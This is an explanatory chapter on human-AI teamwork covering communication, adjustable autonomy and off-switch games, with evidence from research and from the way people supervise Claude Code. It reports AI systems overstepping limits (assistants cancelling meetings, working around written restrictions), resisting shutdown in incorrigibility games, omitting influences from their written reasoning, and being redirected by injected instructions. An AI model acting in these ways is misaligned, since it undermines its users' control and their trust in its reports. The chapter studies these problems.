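Editing the plan is worthwhile when the person knows things the agent doesn't and the task is long. For a short, familiar errand, approval is probably enough, and if Ana and the robot can see each other and undo their mistakes, they may not need an explicit plan at all. The parcel is familiar, but a mistake after 16:25 can't be undone. The robot could therefore show Ana three lines, each with a step, a name and a finishing time, and let her swap the names. She could read them in a few seconds and see who was assigned to "carry".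 A long discussion would defeat the plan's purpose, because at 16:20 they have only five minutes to spare.

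## Keeping each other informed while acting

On another afternoon Ana and the robot have two parcels to send. The robot leaves with the first at 16:00. At 16:15, as Ana starts on the second by printing its label, the robot reaches the depot and finds that a burst pipe has closed it for the day. The parcels can't get there by 17:00, so the robot drops the goal, goes home and recharges in the garage. Ana doesn't know this and keeps packing in the kitchen until 16:40. She arrives at the depot at 16:55 and finds it locked. A message from the robot at 16:15 would have saved her 40 minutes.

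The robot has done nothing that individual commitment forbids, because an agent must drop a persistent goal once it believes the goal is impossible. The definition doesn't mention Ana. Adding a condition that each knows what the other intends wouldn't help either, as the failed convoy showed.

### The joint persistent goal

Levesque and colleagues show that treating Ana and the robot as a single agent, and replacing "believes" in the definition with "mutually believe", doesn't repair it. Under the revised definition, the pair would keep their goal until they mutually believed that it was achieved or impossible. But at 16:15 the robot alone learns that the goal is impossible and has to drop it. The two no longer share the goal, yet they don't mutually believe that it is impossible. The definition doesn't allow this, so it implies that they never had a joint goal. People could have joint goals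 under this definition only if nobody ever learned privately that a goal was achieved or impossible.

Letting the joint goal lapse as soon as mutual belief lapses would be too weak, since a moment's doubt about the other party would then end it. Levesque and colleagues instead define a weak goal, which a team member can still have after giving up on the goal itself. Agent x has the weak goal p towards y when one of three things is true:

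- x doesn't believe p is true yet, and wants it to become true: ¬BEL(x, p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇p)
- x believes p is true, and wants x and y to believe this mutually: BEL(x, p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇MB(x, y, p))
- x believes p will never be true, and wants x and y to believe that mutually: BEL(x, □¬p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇MB(x, y, □¬p))

Here ◇ means "eventually", □ means "always", and MB stands for mutual belief. Ana and the robot have a joint persistent goal p, for a reason q, if:

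1. They mutually believe that p is not yet true.
2. They mutually believe that they both want p to become true.
3. They mutually believe that each has p as a weak goal, and this lasts until they mutually believe that p is true, that p will never be true, or that q no longer holds.

In the example, p is "both parcels are at the depot by 17:00" and q might be "Ana still wants to send them".

The robot's duty to tell Ana follows from its weak goal. At 16:15 the robot believes that p will never be true, so it can't still want p to become true. It also doesn't believe that p is already true. But Ana doesn't yet know that the parcels can't get there, so the two don't mutually believe that p is impossible, and the robot's weak goal has to continue. It can now only be a goal that they both come to mutually believe this. The robot must keep this new goal until it succeeds, unless it changes its mind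 about the depot. It usually has to send a message to succeed, unless Ana is there to see the locked door herself.

The same argument applies when the robot succeeds: if it delivers both parcels, it still has to tell Ana. Levesque and colleagues use this to explain why contracts name concrete deliverables, since whoever does the work must also be able to show that it is done.

The definition also requires Ana to keep packing when she merely suspects that something has gone wrong. She can rely on the robot to tell her if she is wasting her time. If both of them gave up at the first doubt, they would abandon many errands that could have succeeded.

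The theory can't describe betrayal. Suppose the robot loses interest in the parcels at 16:05. We would like to say that it has violated a joint commitment, but Smith and Cohen admit in a footnote to *Toward a semantics for an agent communications language* that the theory lets us say only that there was no such commitment to begin with. Gilbert's account does better here because it gives Ana grounds for complaint.

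### Requests, confirmations and lost messages

Smith and Cohen also show how two agents can form a joint persistent goal by talking. Suppose Ana asks the robot to print a label. In their analysis, her request commits her before the robot has answered. If she finds an old label in a drawer, she has to tell the robot that she no longer needs one. She also has to repeat the request if she believes the robot didn't receive it.

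If the robot confirms, it and Ana have a joint persistent goal that the robot print the label. If the robot refuses, Ana owes it nothing further, though she may still want the label and print it herself. A counteroffer, such as "I can't print it, but I could fetch one from the copy shop", combines a refusal with a promise to accept a different request.

Ending the commitment takes two more messages. When the robot reports that it has printed the label, it knows that the job is finished, but it doesn't know whether Ana accepts this, because she might find the label smudged. They mutually believe that the label is ready only after she replies that she believes the report, and this mutual belief releases them both.

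This assumes that agents are sincere and that messages arrive. Levesque and colleagues likewise assume that the parties can always reach mutual belief. They can't if messages may get lost. After the robot sends its report, it doesn't know whether Ana has it. She can acknowledge it, but then she doesn't know whether her acknowledgement arrived, and so on. Suppose some fixed number of messages were enough for both parties to act together. The sender of the last message can't tell whether it arrived and acts anyway, so that message wasn't needed. The same reasoning applies to each earlier message, so no messages would be needed at all. Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses published the standard analysis of this problem in 1990.

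For most of the afternoon this doesn't matter. Ana needs to know that the depot is closed, but she can stop packing without knowing that the robot knows that she knows. If one message in ten gets lost, sending three copies reduces the chance of losing them all to one in a thousand. The problem is more serious when acting alone would do harm, as when two people lift a heavy box and neither should start without the other. They can watch each other's hands, which is more reliable than exchanging messages. When that isn't possible, they can agree in advance that the commitment expires at a certain time.

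### STEAM and the crashed scout

The largest early test of these ideas used simulated helicopter pilots. In October 1995 Milind Tambe's group entered a company of them in a three-day military exercise with up to 400 simulated agents. Each pilot had about 1,000 rules, including hand-written plans for coordinating with the others. Tambe reports in *Teamwork in Real-world, Dynamic Environments* that the pilots flew adequately but failed as a team. In one run, the company stopped at a holding point while a scout flew ahead to check the area. The scout crashed into a hillside, and the others waited indefinitely for its report. In another, the commander recognised that the mission was over and flew home without telling the others, much as the robot did.

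A programmer can write a special rule for crashed scouts only after a scout has crashed. Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* describes a 1997 alternative, STEAM (a Shell for TEAMwork), which gives every agent the same general model of what team members owe each other. STEAM is based on joint persistent goals, layered as intentions are in a SharedPlan. A company has a joint goal to carry out its mission, another for each step that involves the whole company, and smaller ones for steps that involve only some of the pilots.

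STEAM also records how each joint step depends on its members. Some steps need every role, some need only one of several, and sometimes one agent's role depends on another's. Waiting at the holding point requires both scouts and non-scouts, so when the scout crashes, the others can infer without a message that the step has become impossible. The duty to tell doesn't help here, because the only agent with the news has crashed. The remaining agents then look for somebody who can take over the role and isn't already essential elsewhere. If they find nobody, they declare the mission a failure and fly home together.

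The model took 283 rules. Tambe reused all of them, and added no new coordination rules, for a second task in which up to 16 pilots carried and escorted troops. In simulated football he reused only 38%, largely because the players couldn't recognise when a team-mate had failed, for instance in making a pass. In benchmark runs of the attack task, STEAM avoided almost all the earlier failures. This is good evidence that a program can apply the duty to tell team-mates without a separate rule for every case. But all the team members were programs that used the same model, so the tests didn't include people, who may fail to acknowledge a message when they are tired.

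### Deciding whether to send a message

An agent that reported every private discovery would be exhausting to work with, and on a battlefield its radio could give it away. Tambe therefore made the duty conditional on the benefit to the team outweighing the cost. Let τ be the probability that the others don't already know the news, C_mt the cost to the team if they don't, and C_c the cost of sending a message. If the team gains B from ending the step properly, staying silent is worth B − τ · C_mt on average, and sending the message is worth B − C_c. The agent should therefore send it when

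τ · C_mt > C_c.

Suppose that interrupting Ana costs half a minute of her time.

| News | Chance she doesn't know | Minutes lost if she doesn't | Expected loss | Tell her? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The depot has closed | 0.95 | 40 | 38 | Yes |
| The label is ready, and she is next to the printer | 0.05 | 2 | 0.1 | No |
| The label is ready, and she is upstairs | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 | Yes |
| The roll of tape in her hand is nearly empty | 0.05 | 15 | 0.75 | Yes |

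The last row resembles a case from the attack task. Pilots flying in good visibility didn't report reaching a waypoint, since everyone could see it. They did report enemy tanks, even though the others had probably seen them too, because missing one would have such serious consequences.

The robot may also be unsure what the news means. Suppose it sees from across the street that the depot's lights are off. Let δ be the probability that the depot really is closed, and C_n the cost of a false alarm. The rule becomes

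δ · τ · C_mt > C_c + (1 − δ) · C_n.

If δ is 0.3 and a false alarm would be as bad for Ana as losing 60 minutes, because she would stop packing and miss the deadline, the left side is 0.3 × 0.95 × 40 = 11.4 and the right side is 0.5 + 0.7 × 60 = 42.5, so the robot shouldn't announce that the depot is closed. STEAM has a weaker message for such cases, which reports a threat to the goal without ending the goal. The robot could say "The lights are off, I'm going to check", and Ana could keep packing.

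Tambe compared three versions of the team. The balanced team used the rule, the cautious team always communicated, and the reckless team rarely did. In the attack task, the balanced and cautious teams of four completed the mission under all six sets of conditions, which varied factors such as visibility and the cost of messages, but the cautious team sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. With more than six pilots, the cautious team couldn't run in real time on Tambe's computer. The reckless team got stuck on the way to the battle position. When a change to the radio channels got it past that point, some of its members were stranded at the battle position.

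The reckless team completed one version of the transport task with only one or two messages. When Tambe changed the scenario so that the transport helicopters arrived late at the meeting point, the reckless team performed inappropriately, while the balanced team coped. Sending few messages therefore works as long as everything goes to plan, like the 35-minute schedule in Ana's kitchen.

The rule handles one piece of news at a time and uses rough values (low, medium or high) for the probabilities and costs. In *Multiagent Teamwork*, Pynadath and Tambe compared such rules with the best possible policy and found a method that makes better decisions than STEAM's but takes more computation. Finding the best policy for a whole team is NEXP-complete, which researchers believe to be far harder than ordinary STRIPS planning. If messages are free, the best policy is to share every observation, and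 the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, like STRIPS planning. Messages between programs on a fast network can be nearly free, but a robot's messages to Ana always have a cost because they interrupt her.

### Movements that show the goal

A robot can also inform Ana through its movements, without sending a message. Suppose the tape and the scissors lie side by side on the table, and she will take whichever the robot leaves. She can start sooner if she can tell early which one it is reaching for.

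Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, distinguish two properties of such a movement. It is predictable if it matches what Ana would expect when she already knows the goal, which usually means a direct reach. It is legible if it lets her infer the goal quickly when she doesn't know it. The robot calculates legibility by applying goal recognition to itself, from her point of view. If it has moved from S to Q along the path ξ, the probability she gives to goal G is

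P(G | ξ) ∝ P(G) · exp(−C(ξ) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S)),

where C(ξ) is the cost of the path so far and V_G is the lowest possible cost of reaching G from a given point. A goal is likely if the robot has made efficient progress towards it. The legibility of a whole movement is the average probability that she gives to the true goal G*, with more weight on the early moments:

legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G* | ξ up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt.

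The weight f(t) can be the time remaining. Suppose that during a direct reach, the probability that the tape is the goal is 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 at three moments with weights of 3, 2 and 1. The reach's score is (1.5 + 1.2 + 0.9) / 6 = 0.60. A reach that first swings out away from the scissors might give 0.7, 0.85 and 0.95, for a score of 0.79. The second movement is longer, but Ana can reach for the scissors earlier.

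A robot should exaggerate its movements only up to a point. In some cases the formula gives ever wider swings higher scores because it is based on an observer who is still comparing the same goals, but real observers start to think that the robot is broken or doing something else. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, limit how inefficient the movement may be. People found the movements easier to read within this limit, but became less confident about what the robot was doing when it went beyond it.

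In an online experiment with 432 recruits, those who watched legible movements guessed correctly earlier on average than those who watched predictable ones, but the effect was small. The best evidence from physical teamwork comes from *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, in which Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had 18 people make tea orders with a robot. The robot fetched a coloured cup while the person collected the ingredients for that colour. When two cups stood close together, people worked out the robot's choice 33% faster with legible than with predictable motion. They didn't finish the order significantly faster, partly because some looked back to check their guess. When the cups were far apart, legible motion had no advantage.

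A third kind of motion, which only reached the cup and avoided collisions, did worst. The comparison was harsh because Dragan and colleagues chose the most misleading path from a small set. Some participants thought the robot was deliberately tricking them, though nobody had programmed it to deceive. Ana may likewise read intentions into a clumsy arm.

### Explanations that correct the person's model

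A robot's movements can show what it is doing but seldom why. Suppose Ana watches the robot set off for the depot, going past the station instead of over the bridge. She thinks it is wasting ten minutes because she doesn't know that the bridge is shut. The plan is fine, but her model of the task differs from the robot's.

Model reconciliation, which Tathagata Chakraborti, Sarath Sreedharan and colleagues introduced in 2017, treats an explanation as a correction to the person's model. The robot keeps its own description of the task and another of what Ana believes. It looks for the fewest corrections to Ana's description that would make its plan one of the best available in it. Here the two descriptions differ because Ana doesn't know that the bridge is shut or that the printer takes 7 minutes instead of 5.

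| What the robot tells Ana | Best plan in her model | The robot's plan in her model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 + 5 + 15 = 40 minutes | 20 + 5 + 25 = 50 minutes |
| The printer takes 7 minutes | 42 minutes | 52 minutes |
| The bridge is shut | 50 minutes | 50 minutes |

The robot can explain itself sufficiently by saying "The bridge is shut", without mentioning the printer. A longer account of its route search would also be accurate, but it wouldn't give Ana the information she was missing.

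The shortest explanation can stop working when the listener learns more. Suppose Ana believes that no trams run today, when in fact they run but don't carry parcels. If a neighbour tells her that the trams are running, the robot's walk will look foolish again until she learns about the parcel rule. A more robust explanation would mention that rule from the start, but it would tell her something she doesn't yet need to know.

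The method relies on the robot's guess about what Ana believes. If she already knows about the bridge and objects to the route because it passes a building site, the explanation doesn't address her objection. The robot may also be wrong about the bridge, which could have reopened at noon. Mirsky and colleagues therefore want people to be able to challenge an explanation's premises and see how the conclusion changes. A robot designed only to make its plan look good could also invent a closed bridge, so designers should restrict it to corrections it believes are true.

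### What language-model agents say and what they do

Language-model agents are good at writing status reports, but the usual loop doesn't commit them to sending any. When a tool fails, the loop normally calls the model again, and the model may try something else without telling anyone. Mirsky and colleagues argue that the surrounding code should keep a record of responsibilities and outstanding commitments, so that a failure leads to coordination and not just to another call. For Ana's robot, the record might include "Ana is relying on me for the label". When printing fails, the code would then use a rule like Tambe's to determine whether to tell her.

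Designers also have to choose what such a message contains. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (Li, Chiossi and colleagues, 2025) offers a framework for this choice. An agent can report its present state ("the printer has jammed"), its reasoning ("I'm reprinting the label because the first one smudged") or what it will do next ("I'll leave at 16:40"). These messages can concern an immediate action, a short sequence of steps or the overall goal, and can reach the person through sight, sound or touch. The paper recommends fuller explanations during planning and in unfamiliar tasks, and brief cues during execution. A brief cue suits the parcel example because Ana doesn't need the robot's reasons at 16:38.

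A message about the robot's intentions helps only if it is true. A language-model agent generates the text of the plan it displays, but its later actions need not follow that plan. Ana can check this fairly easily by comparing the plan with a log of what the robot did. A match doesn't prove that the plan guided the robot, because the robot might have done the same things anyway. A tester can find out by editing the displayed plan to name a different depot. If the robot still goes to the old one, the plan wasn't guiding it.

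Written reasoning is harder to check because it concerns causes inside the model. Mirsky and colleagues point out that such reasoning can omit factors that influenced an answer, and that a fluent explanation may persuade people to accept a recommendation without revealing its real basis. To measure such omissions, researchers at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer (*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, 2025). In cases where the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

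Both models are now old, and a hint in an exam question is very different from a household errand. Newer models may not produce any written reasoning to check. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

Ana can still rely on some messages more than others. Code that has checked the printer can send "The label is ready", whatever the model writes. "I'll leave at 16:40" is a prediction she can test at 16:40. "I chose the station route because the bridge is shut" is useful because she can check the bridge, even if the robot chose the route for some other reason. She can't easily verify that the reason the robot gives is its real one, so a designer should avoid making her safety or money depend on that.

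### How poor communication shows

The clearest sign of a missing message is that one party keeps working towards something the other knows is impossible, or waits for something that isn't coming. An evaluator can find such cases by recording when each party learned of an event that affected the goal. In the opening example, the robot knew at 16:15 and Ana at 16:55, a gap of 40 minutes. The gap matters only if knowing earlier would have changed what she did.

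When the robot communicates too much, Ana stops reading its messages or turns off the notifications, and then misses the one about the depot. Each message may seem to take little of her attention, but a robot that sends twenty times too many also makes her less likely to read the next one. Tambe's rule leaves this out because it treats the cost of a message as separate from the chance that anyone takes it in.

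A team that communicates badly can still do well when nothing goes wrong, as the reckless pilots did until the transports arrived late. Evaluators should therefore arrange for things to go wrong in ways that only one party can see. They might close the depot after the robot has left, or have Ana find a ready-made label in a drawer while the robot is on its way to the copy shop.

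## Deciding who decides

Nobody can walk to the depot this afternoon, so at 14:55 the robot tells Ana that the parcel needs a courier. She doesn't answer, and the courier stops taking bookings at 15:00. Even after the message, it is unclear whether the robot may spend 8 euros of her money. If it books, she may have paid for a courier when the parcel could have gone tomorrow. Waiting is also a decision, because the parcel then stays at home.

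In a report by the multi-agent research community, Mirsky and colleagues observe that people usually specify the result they want much more explicitly than which decisions the agent may make along the way. A user may let an agent gather information but expect to make the important decisions herself. The agent then has to choose whether to act, ask, wait, interrupt, refuse or hand over control, sometimes when an action is already under way.

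### Levels of automation

Engineers often use a level of automation to describe how much a machine may decide. The best-known scale, dating from Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank's work in 1978, has ten levels. At level 1 the person does everything herself, and at level 10 the machine decides and acts without regard to her. At level 5 the machine carries out its suggestion only if she approves, while at level 6 it goes ahead unless she objects within a limited time. If Ana doesn't answer, a level 6 robot books the courier, but a level 5 robot doesn't.

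One level for the whole errand is too coarse. At level 5 throughout, the robot would need Ana's approval to look up the courier's price. At level 7, where the machine acts first and tells her afterwards, it would spend her money without asking. It makes more sense to set a level for each decision:

| Decision | Level | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up the courier's price | 8 | Looks it up, and tells Ana if she asks |
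| Reprinting a smudged label | 7 | Reprints it, then tells her |
| Packing ten minutes later than planned | 6 | Announces the change and makes it unless she objects |
| Paying the courier 8 euros | 5 | Books only if she agrees |
| Sending the parcel today or tomorrow | 4 | Makes a suggestion and leaves the rest to her |

Even a single decision may need more than one level of authority. Mirsky and colleagues note that authority can differ between gathering information, analysing it, choosing and acting. For example, the robot could compare couriers freely but still need permission to pay one.

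Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib (2026), in *From Proposal to Execution*, build such distinctions into an MDP by separating the proposal of an action from its evaluation and execution. Their robot can carry out an action, advise it or request authorisation for it. What happens next depends on the current level of autonomy and how much attention the person can spare. If she is too busy to evaluate a suggestion, the robot can switch to a fallback, which designers still have to choose. The model assumes that the robot can observe her attention, which is hard when Ana is upstairs.

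### Asking or acting

A simple calculation can settle many cases. Suppose Ana walks into the hall again and the robot is 0.76 sure that she is going to the depot. Acting on a wrong guess would cost her 10 minutes, and answering a question would cost her 1. The expected loss from acting is

(1 − 0.76) × 10 = 2.4 minutes,

so the robot should ask. In general, if p is the probability that its guess is right, L the loss from a wrong act and c the cost of a question, the robot should act when

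(1 − p) · L < c, or equivalently p > 1 − c/L.

Here the robot would act without asking only if it were more than 0.9 sure. Now suppose Ana is on the phone, so the robot would have to wait for her answer and asking would take 3 minutes. This is more than 2.4, so the robot should act, although it is no surer of her goal than before. If a wrong act would lose her 100 minutes, the robot should still ask unless it is more than 0.97 sure.

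The calculation assumes that Ana will eventually answer and that her answer will be correct. If following her answer leads to the wrong act with probability e, the expected loss from asking is c + e · L. If the question takes 1 minute, asking stops being worthwhile once e exceeds 14%. Ana will rarely be wrong about where she is going, but she could easily be wrong about when the courier stops taking bookings.

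### What went wrong with the Electric Elves

The Electric Elves were software assistants at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. In 2000, members of a research group each had one, called Friday, which rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and volunteered its user for presentations. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes how the first version learned two sets of rules from its user's answers, one for what to do and one for whether to leave the decision to the user.

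When the rules told Friday to ask, it waited indefinitely for a reply, while colleagues sat in the meeting room not knowing whether its user was coming. The designers then had Friday act on its own after five minutes without an answer. Coordination improved, but there were some dramatic failures:

- Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
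- Pynadath's Friday reached the time limit and wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting.
- One Friday postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he was unwilling to give.

The time limit did not depend on how much harm a mistake would do. After five minutes without a reply, it may be reasonable to order someone's usual sandwich, but not to cancel a meeting with the director. The repeated postponements had a different cause. Each one followed a learned rule correctly, but Friday did not look ahead to their combined effect on the other people.

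### Planning for silence

Scerri and colleagues replaced the rules with transfer-of-control strategies, which plan in advance what to do if nobody answers. They write H for giving the decision to the human, A for letting the agent decide, and D for changing the arrangements to buy time. H(5)A therefore means asking the user, waiting up to five minutes and then deciding without her. The expected value of a strategy H(T)A is

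∫₀ᵀ P(t) [Q_H − W(t)] dt + (1 − F(T)) [Q_A − W(T)].

P(t) is the probability density of an answer at time t, and F(T) is the probability of an answer by time T. Q_H and Q_A are the expected values of the human's and the agent's decisions, assumed constant here, and W(t) is the value lost by waiting until t.

In the earlier example, Ana is still silent at 14:55. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that she wants to pay for the courier. If she does, booking is worth 22 euros to her (30 for the delivery minus the 8-euro fee). If she doesn't, it wastes the fee. There is a 50% chance that she will answer by 14:59. If she doesn't, there is a 60% chance that she will answer in the next ten minutes. At 14:59, the courier would hold a slot until 15:10 for an extra euro, which Ana has allowed in advance.

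| Strategy | What the robot does | Expected value in euros |
|---|---|---|
| A | Books at once | 0.6 × 22 − 0.4 × 8 = 10.00 |
| H | Asks, and never books without an answer | 0.5 × 13.20 = 6.60 |
| H(4)A | Asks, then books at 14:59 if she is silent | 0.5 × 13.20 + 0.5 × 10 = 11.60 |
| H(4)DH(10)A | Asks, pays to hold the slot, then books at 15:09 if she is still silent | 12.06 |

The figure 13.20 is the value of Ana's own decision, since she books only when she wants to. The longest strategy is best here, but Scerri and colleagues prove that no single strategy is best in every situation. The agent should take a decision back when waiting longer is expected to lose more than the person's better judgement would add. Gaining time helps most when the chance of a reply is moderate. The extra ten minutes are wasted if Ana almost never replies, and unnecessary if she is about to reply.

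Ana may not trust the robot's estimate of 60%, so she could forbid the robot to book without her approval. Its best remaining option is then to ask, pay to hold the slot and keep waiting, which is worth 10.06 euros. Her veto costs her 2 euros on average if the estimate is right, and protects her if it is badly wrong. Users of the Electric Elves could set such constraints. Some forbade Friday to move meetings to lunchtime, and others forbade it to act alone in certain situations.

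The new version of Friday chose its strategies with an MDP that had 2,800 states for each meeting. Over seven months, the assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings and did not repeat any of the four types of failure. As Scerri and colleagues raised the penalty for rescheduling in the model, Friday asked its user more often at first, then less often. It could safely reschedule without asking when the penalty was low, and safely decide not to reschedule when the penalty was very high.

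This evidence from daily use is encouraging, but there were only about ten users, all from the research group, and no simultaneous comparison with the old version. The MDP also assumed that a user who answered was right. Some people adapted to their assistants in ways the designers hadn't intended, such as arriving a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting.

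### The off-switch game

Ana might also want to stop the robot after it has decided to act. Like Omohundro's chess-playing robot, an agent with a fixed goal has a reason to prevent this. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows that the agent's uncertainty about what the person wants can remove this reason.

In their game, a machine can act without consulting the person, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, she can let it go ahead or switch it off. The action is worth U to her, and switching the machine off is worth 0. The machine's goal is to do what is best for her, but it doesn't know U. Acting without consulting her is worth E[U], the average of the possible values of U, weighted by the probability the machine assigns to each. If she stops the action exactly when U is negative, waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. This is at least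 as high as both E[U] and 0, because waiting keeps the good outcomes and replaces the bad ones with 0. If the machine assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U, waiting is strictly better than either alternative.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. Rob, an AI assistant, could book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob is uncertain of the hotel's value to her, which it treats as equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice says yes, in which case the hotel is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. If the range is instead −10 to 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so Rob has a much weaker reason to ask.

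The result depends on the person's judgement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. They also consider people who usually decide well but sometimes make mistakes. If the machine's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C).

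Here π(U) is the probability that the person lets an action of value U go ahead, π′ is how fast this probability rises with U, and C is the event that she overrules the machine's best guess. The first term is large when the machine is uncertain and her choices depend strongly on U. The second is what the machine would lose if she overruled it at random. Designers can't simply make the machine as uncertain as possible, because it would then defer more but be less useful.

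Critics have shown that the result fails when other assumptions change. Neth points out that Rob may mishear the answer. With the range −10 to 90, asking is no longer worthwhile if Rob confuses yes and no more than about 1.2% of the time. With the range −40 to 60, asking remains worthwhile up to an error rate of about 31%. Rob may also not value information, because some decision rules that give extra weight to the worst case can favour avoiding evidence that might be misleading.

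The game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, an assistant has code for deleting files. Only the user knows which of two operating system versions her computer runs, and only the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely.

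| User's system | Value of running old code | Value of running new code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user's best response is to allow the code only on version 2, which is worth (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1 on average. The assistant does better if it runs old code without asking and waits only with new code, which is worth (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. It bypasses a perfectly rational user here because it can't tell her which code it has. If it could tell her everything it had observed, it could safely leave the decision to her. But Garber and colleagues prove that partial communication can make the best assistant defer less.

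A more serious problem arises when the machine's model of what people want is wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which the machine's reward function has a 10% chance of containing a sign error. A machine with this error ignores shutdown instructions because it has no uncertainty about the faulty part of its model. The possible losses are so large that the game has a negative expected value for the person whatever she does. A hard-coded rule that makes the machine obey the instructions restores a positive expected value, but only if the machine can't avoid the situations in which the shutdown button works.

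Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, consider repeated games and games where asking for feedback reduces the payoff. In a repeated game, a machine told to switch off may stay on because it could still propose something better. Giving the person a third answer, "wait", solves this. When asking reduces the payoff, the machine will sometimes act without asking, as in the ask-or-act calculation. They consider this partly desirable, because a robot that asked permission to pick up each mug would be practically useless. In their examples, machines that fail to defer usually pause or look for more information, and are unlikely to carry out the action the person rejected.

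Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* responds to such objections by proposing that deference be a separate goal that always outranks the task. It adds goals for keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth and limiting side effects. Nayebi proves that an agent with these priorities defers in the partially observed game too, but the proof doesn't ensure that a trained system will have them.

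The off-switch game supports building machines that remain uncertain about people's wishes, but is a poor reason to rely on that uncertainty alone. Neth also notes that nothing in the design of language models obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility, so neither the theorem nor the objections directly predict what these models will do. Ana's robot should have a switch that cuts its power without going through the software that chooses its actions.

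### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence from current products, based on millions of interactions with the company's models. Much of this evidence concerns Claude Code, a programming agent. By default, it asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn on automatic approval.

| How users supervise Claude Code | New users | Experienced users |
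|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. These figures suggest that as people gain experience, they shift from checking each step in advance to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. But experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and some of the increase in automatic approval may reflect people changing a default they found inconvenient.

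Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it does so more often than people interrupt it. It most often stops to offer a choice between approaches (35% of these stops), and less often to get approval or confirmation for an action (11%). People most often interrupt it to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). Anthropic acknowledges that the frequency of Claude Code's questions doesn't show that it asks the right ones.

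In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way and 0.8% appeared irreversible. A Claude model classified the actions and tended to overestimate human involvement, so the true share is probably below 73%. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can often test a result before using it, whereas Ana can't test a courier booking this way.

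Formal approval may involve little real checking. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, and gu-log (2026), a technology blog, calls instant approval "security theater". The approval rate alone doesn't prove inattention, because a careful person would also approve 93% of requests if 93% were fine. But it does suggest that many of the questions weren't worth asking. If 7% of actions taken without asking would be wrong, and each question does one unit of harm by interrupting the user, asking is worthwhile only when a wrong action would do more than 1/0.07, or about 14, units of harm.

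Claude Code users who didn't want to approve each action could originally use a sandbox, which isolates the agent's tools from the rest of the computer, or a mode that skips permission checks. In March 2026 Anthropic described an "auto mode", in which another AI model approves actions in the person's place. The software developer Simon Willison argued in August that this is better than constant approval requests, since people who must click "OK" every few steps won't keep the agent safe. He also pointed out that auto mode would not have prevented the action in 11% of the cases under discussion. He worries most about malicious instructions hidden in material that the agent reads. For example, someone could send Ana's robot a fake message from the courier with instructions to pay a different account.

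Anthropic recommends against rules that require people to approve every action. It has a commercial interest in agents that run with fewer interruptions, but Mirsky and colleagues independently warn that repeated requests can become a burden. They add that referring a decision to a person does not help if she lacks the context, time or expertise to make it. At 14:59, Ana needs a request such as "Book the courier for 8 euros? Bookings close in one minute", because "Approve action?" alone would be almost useless to her.

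Mirsky and colleagues want the rules for when an agent acts, asks or returns control to consider whether the action is reversible, what the agent is permitted to do and whether the person is available. Users should also be able to limit an agent's money, tools and tasks without approving every step. Ana could let the robot spend up to 2 euros on its own, require approval for larger sums, and forbid it to change other people's bookings. The payment software should enforce the spending limit, because language-model agents have sometimes worked around restrictions given only as written instructions.

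### Signs that the wrong party is deciding

If the robot asks too much, Ana's answers rarely change what it does. Designers can detect this by having the robot record, before each question, what it would do without asking. If it asks too little, she often reverses or interrupts its actions. If it has a bad plan for when she doesn't answer, deadlines pass while a question is still open, or it takes drastic action just after a time limit expires, such as cancelling the research meeting.

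How much autonomy an agent has is a poor measure of success. An agent can learn that people delegate more after a smooth afternoon, which gives it a reason to avoid awkward questions. Mirsky and colleagues insist that gaining autonomy should not replace respect for the limits a user has chosen. The log should also include how long Ana took to answer, because if she approved the cancellation of the neighbour's booking within half a second, she probably didn't read the request.

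## Testing whether the human and the machine work well together

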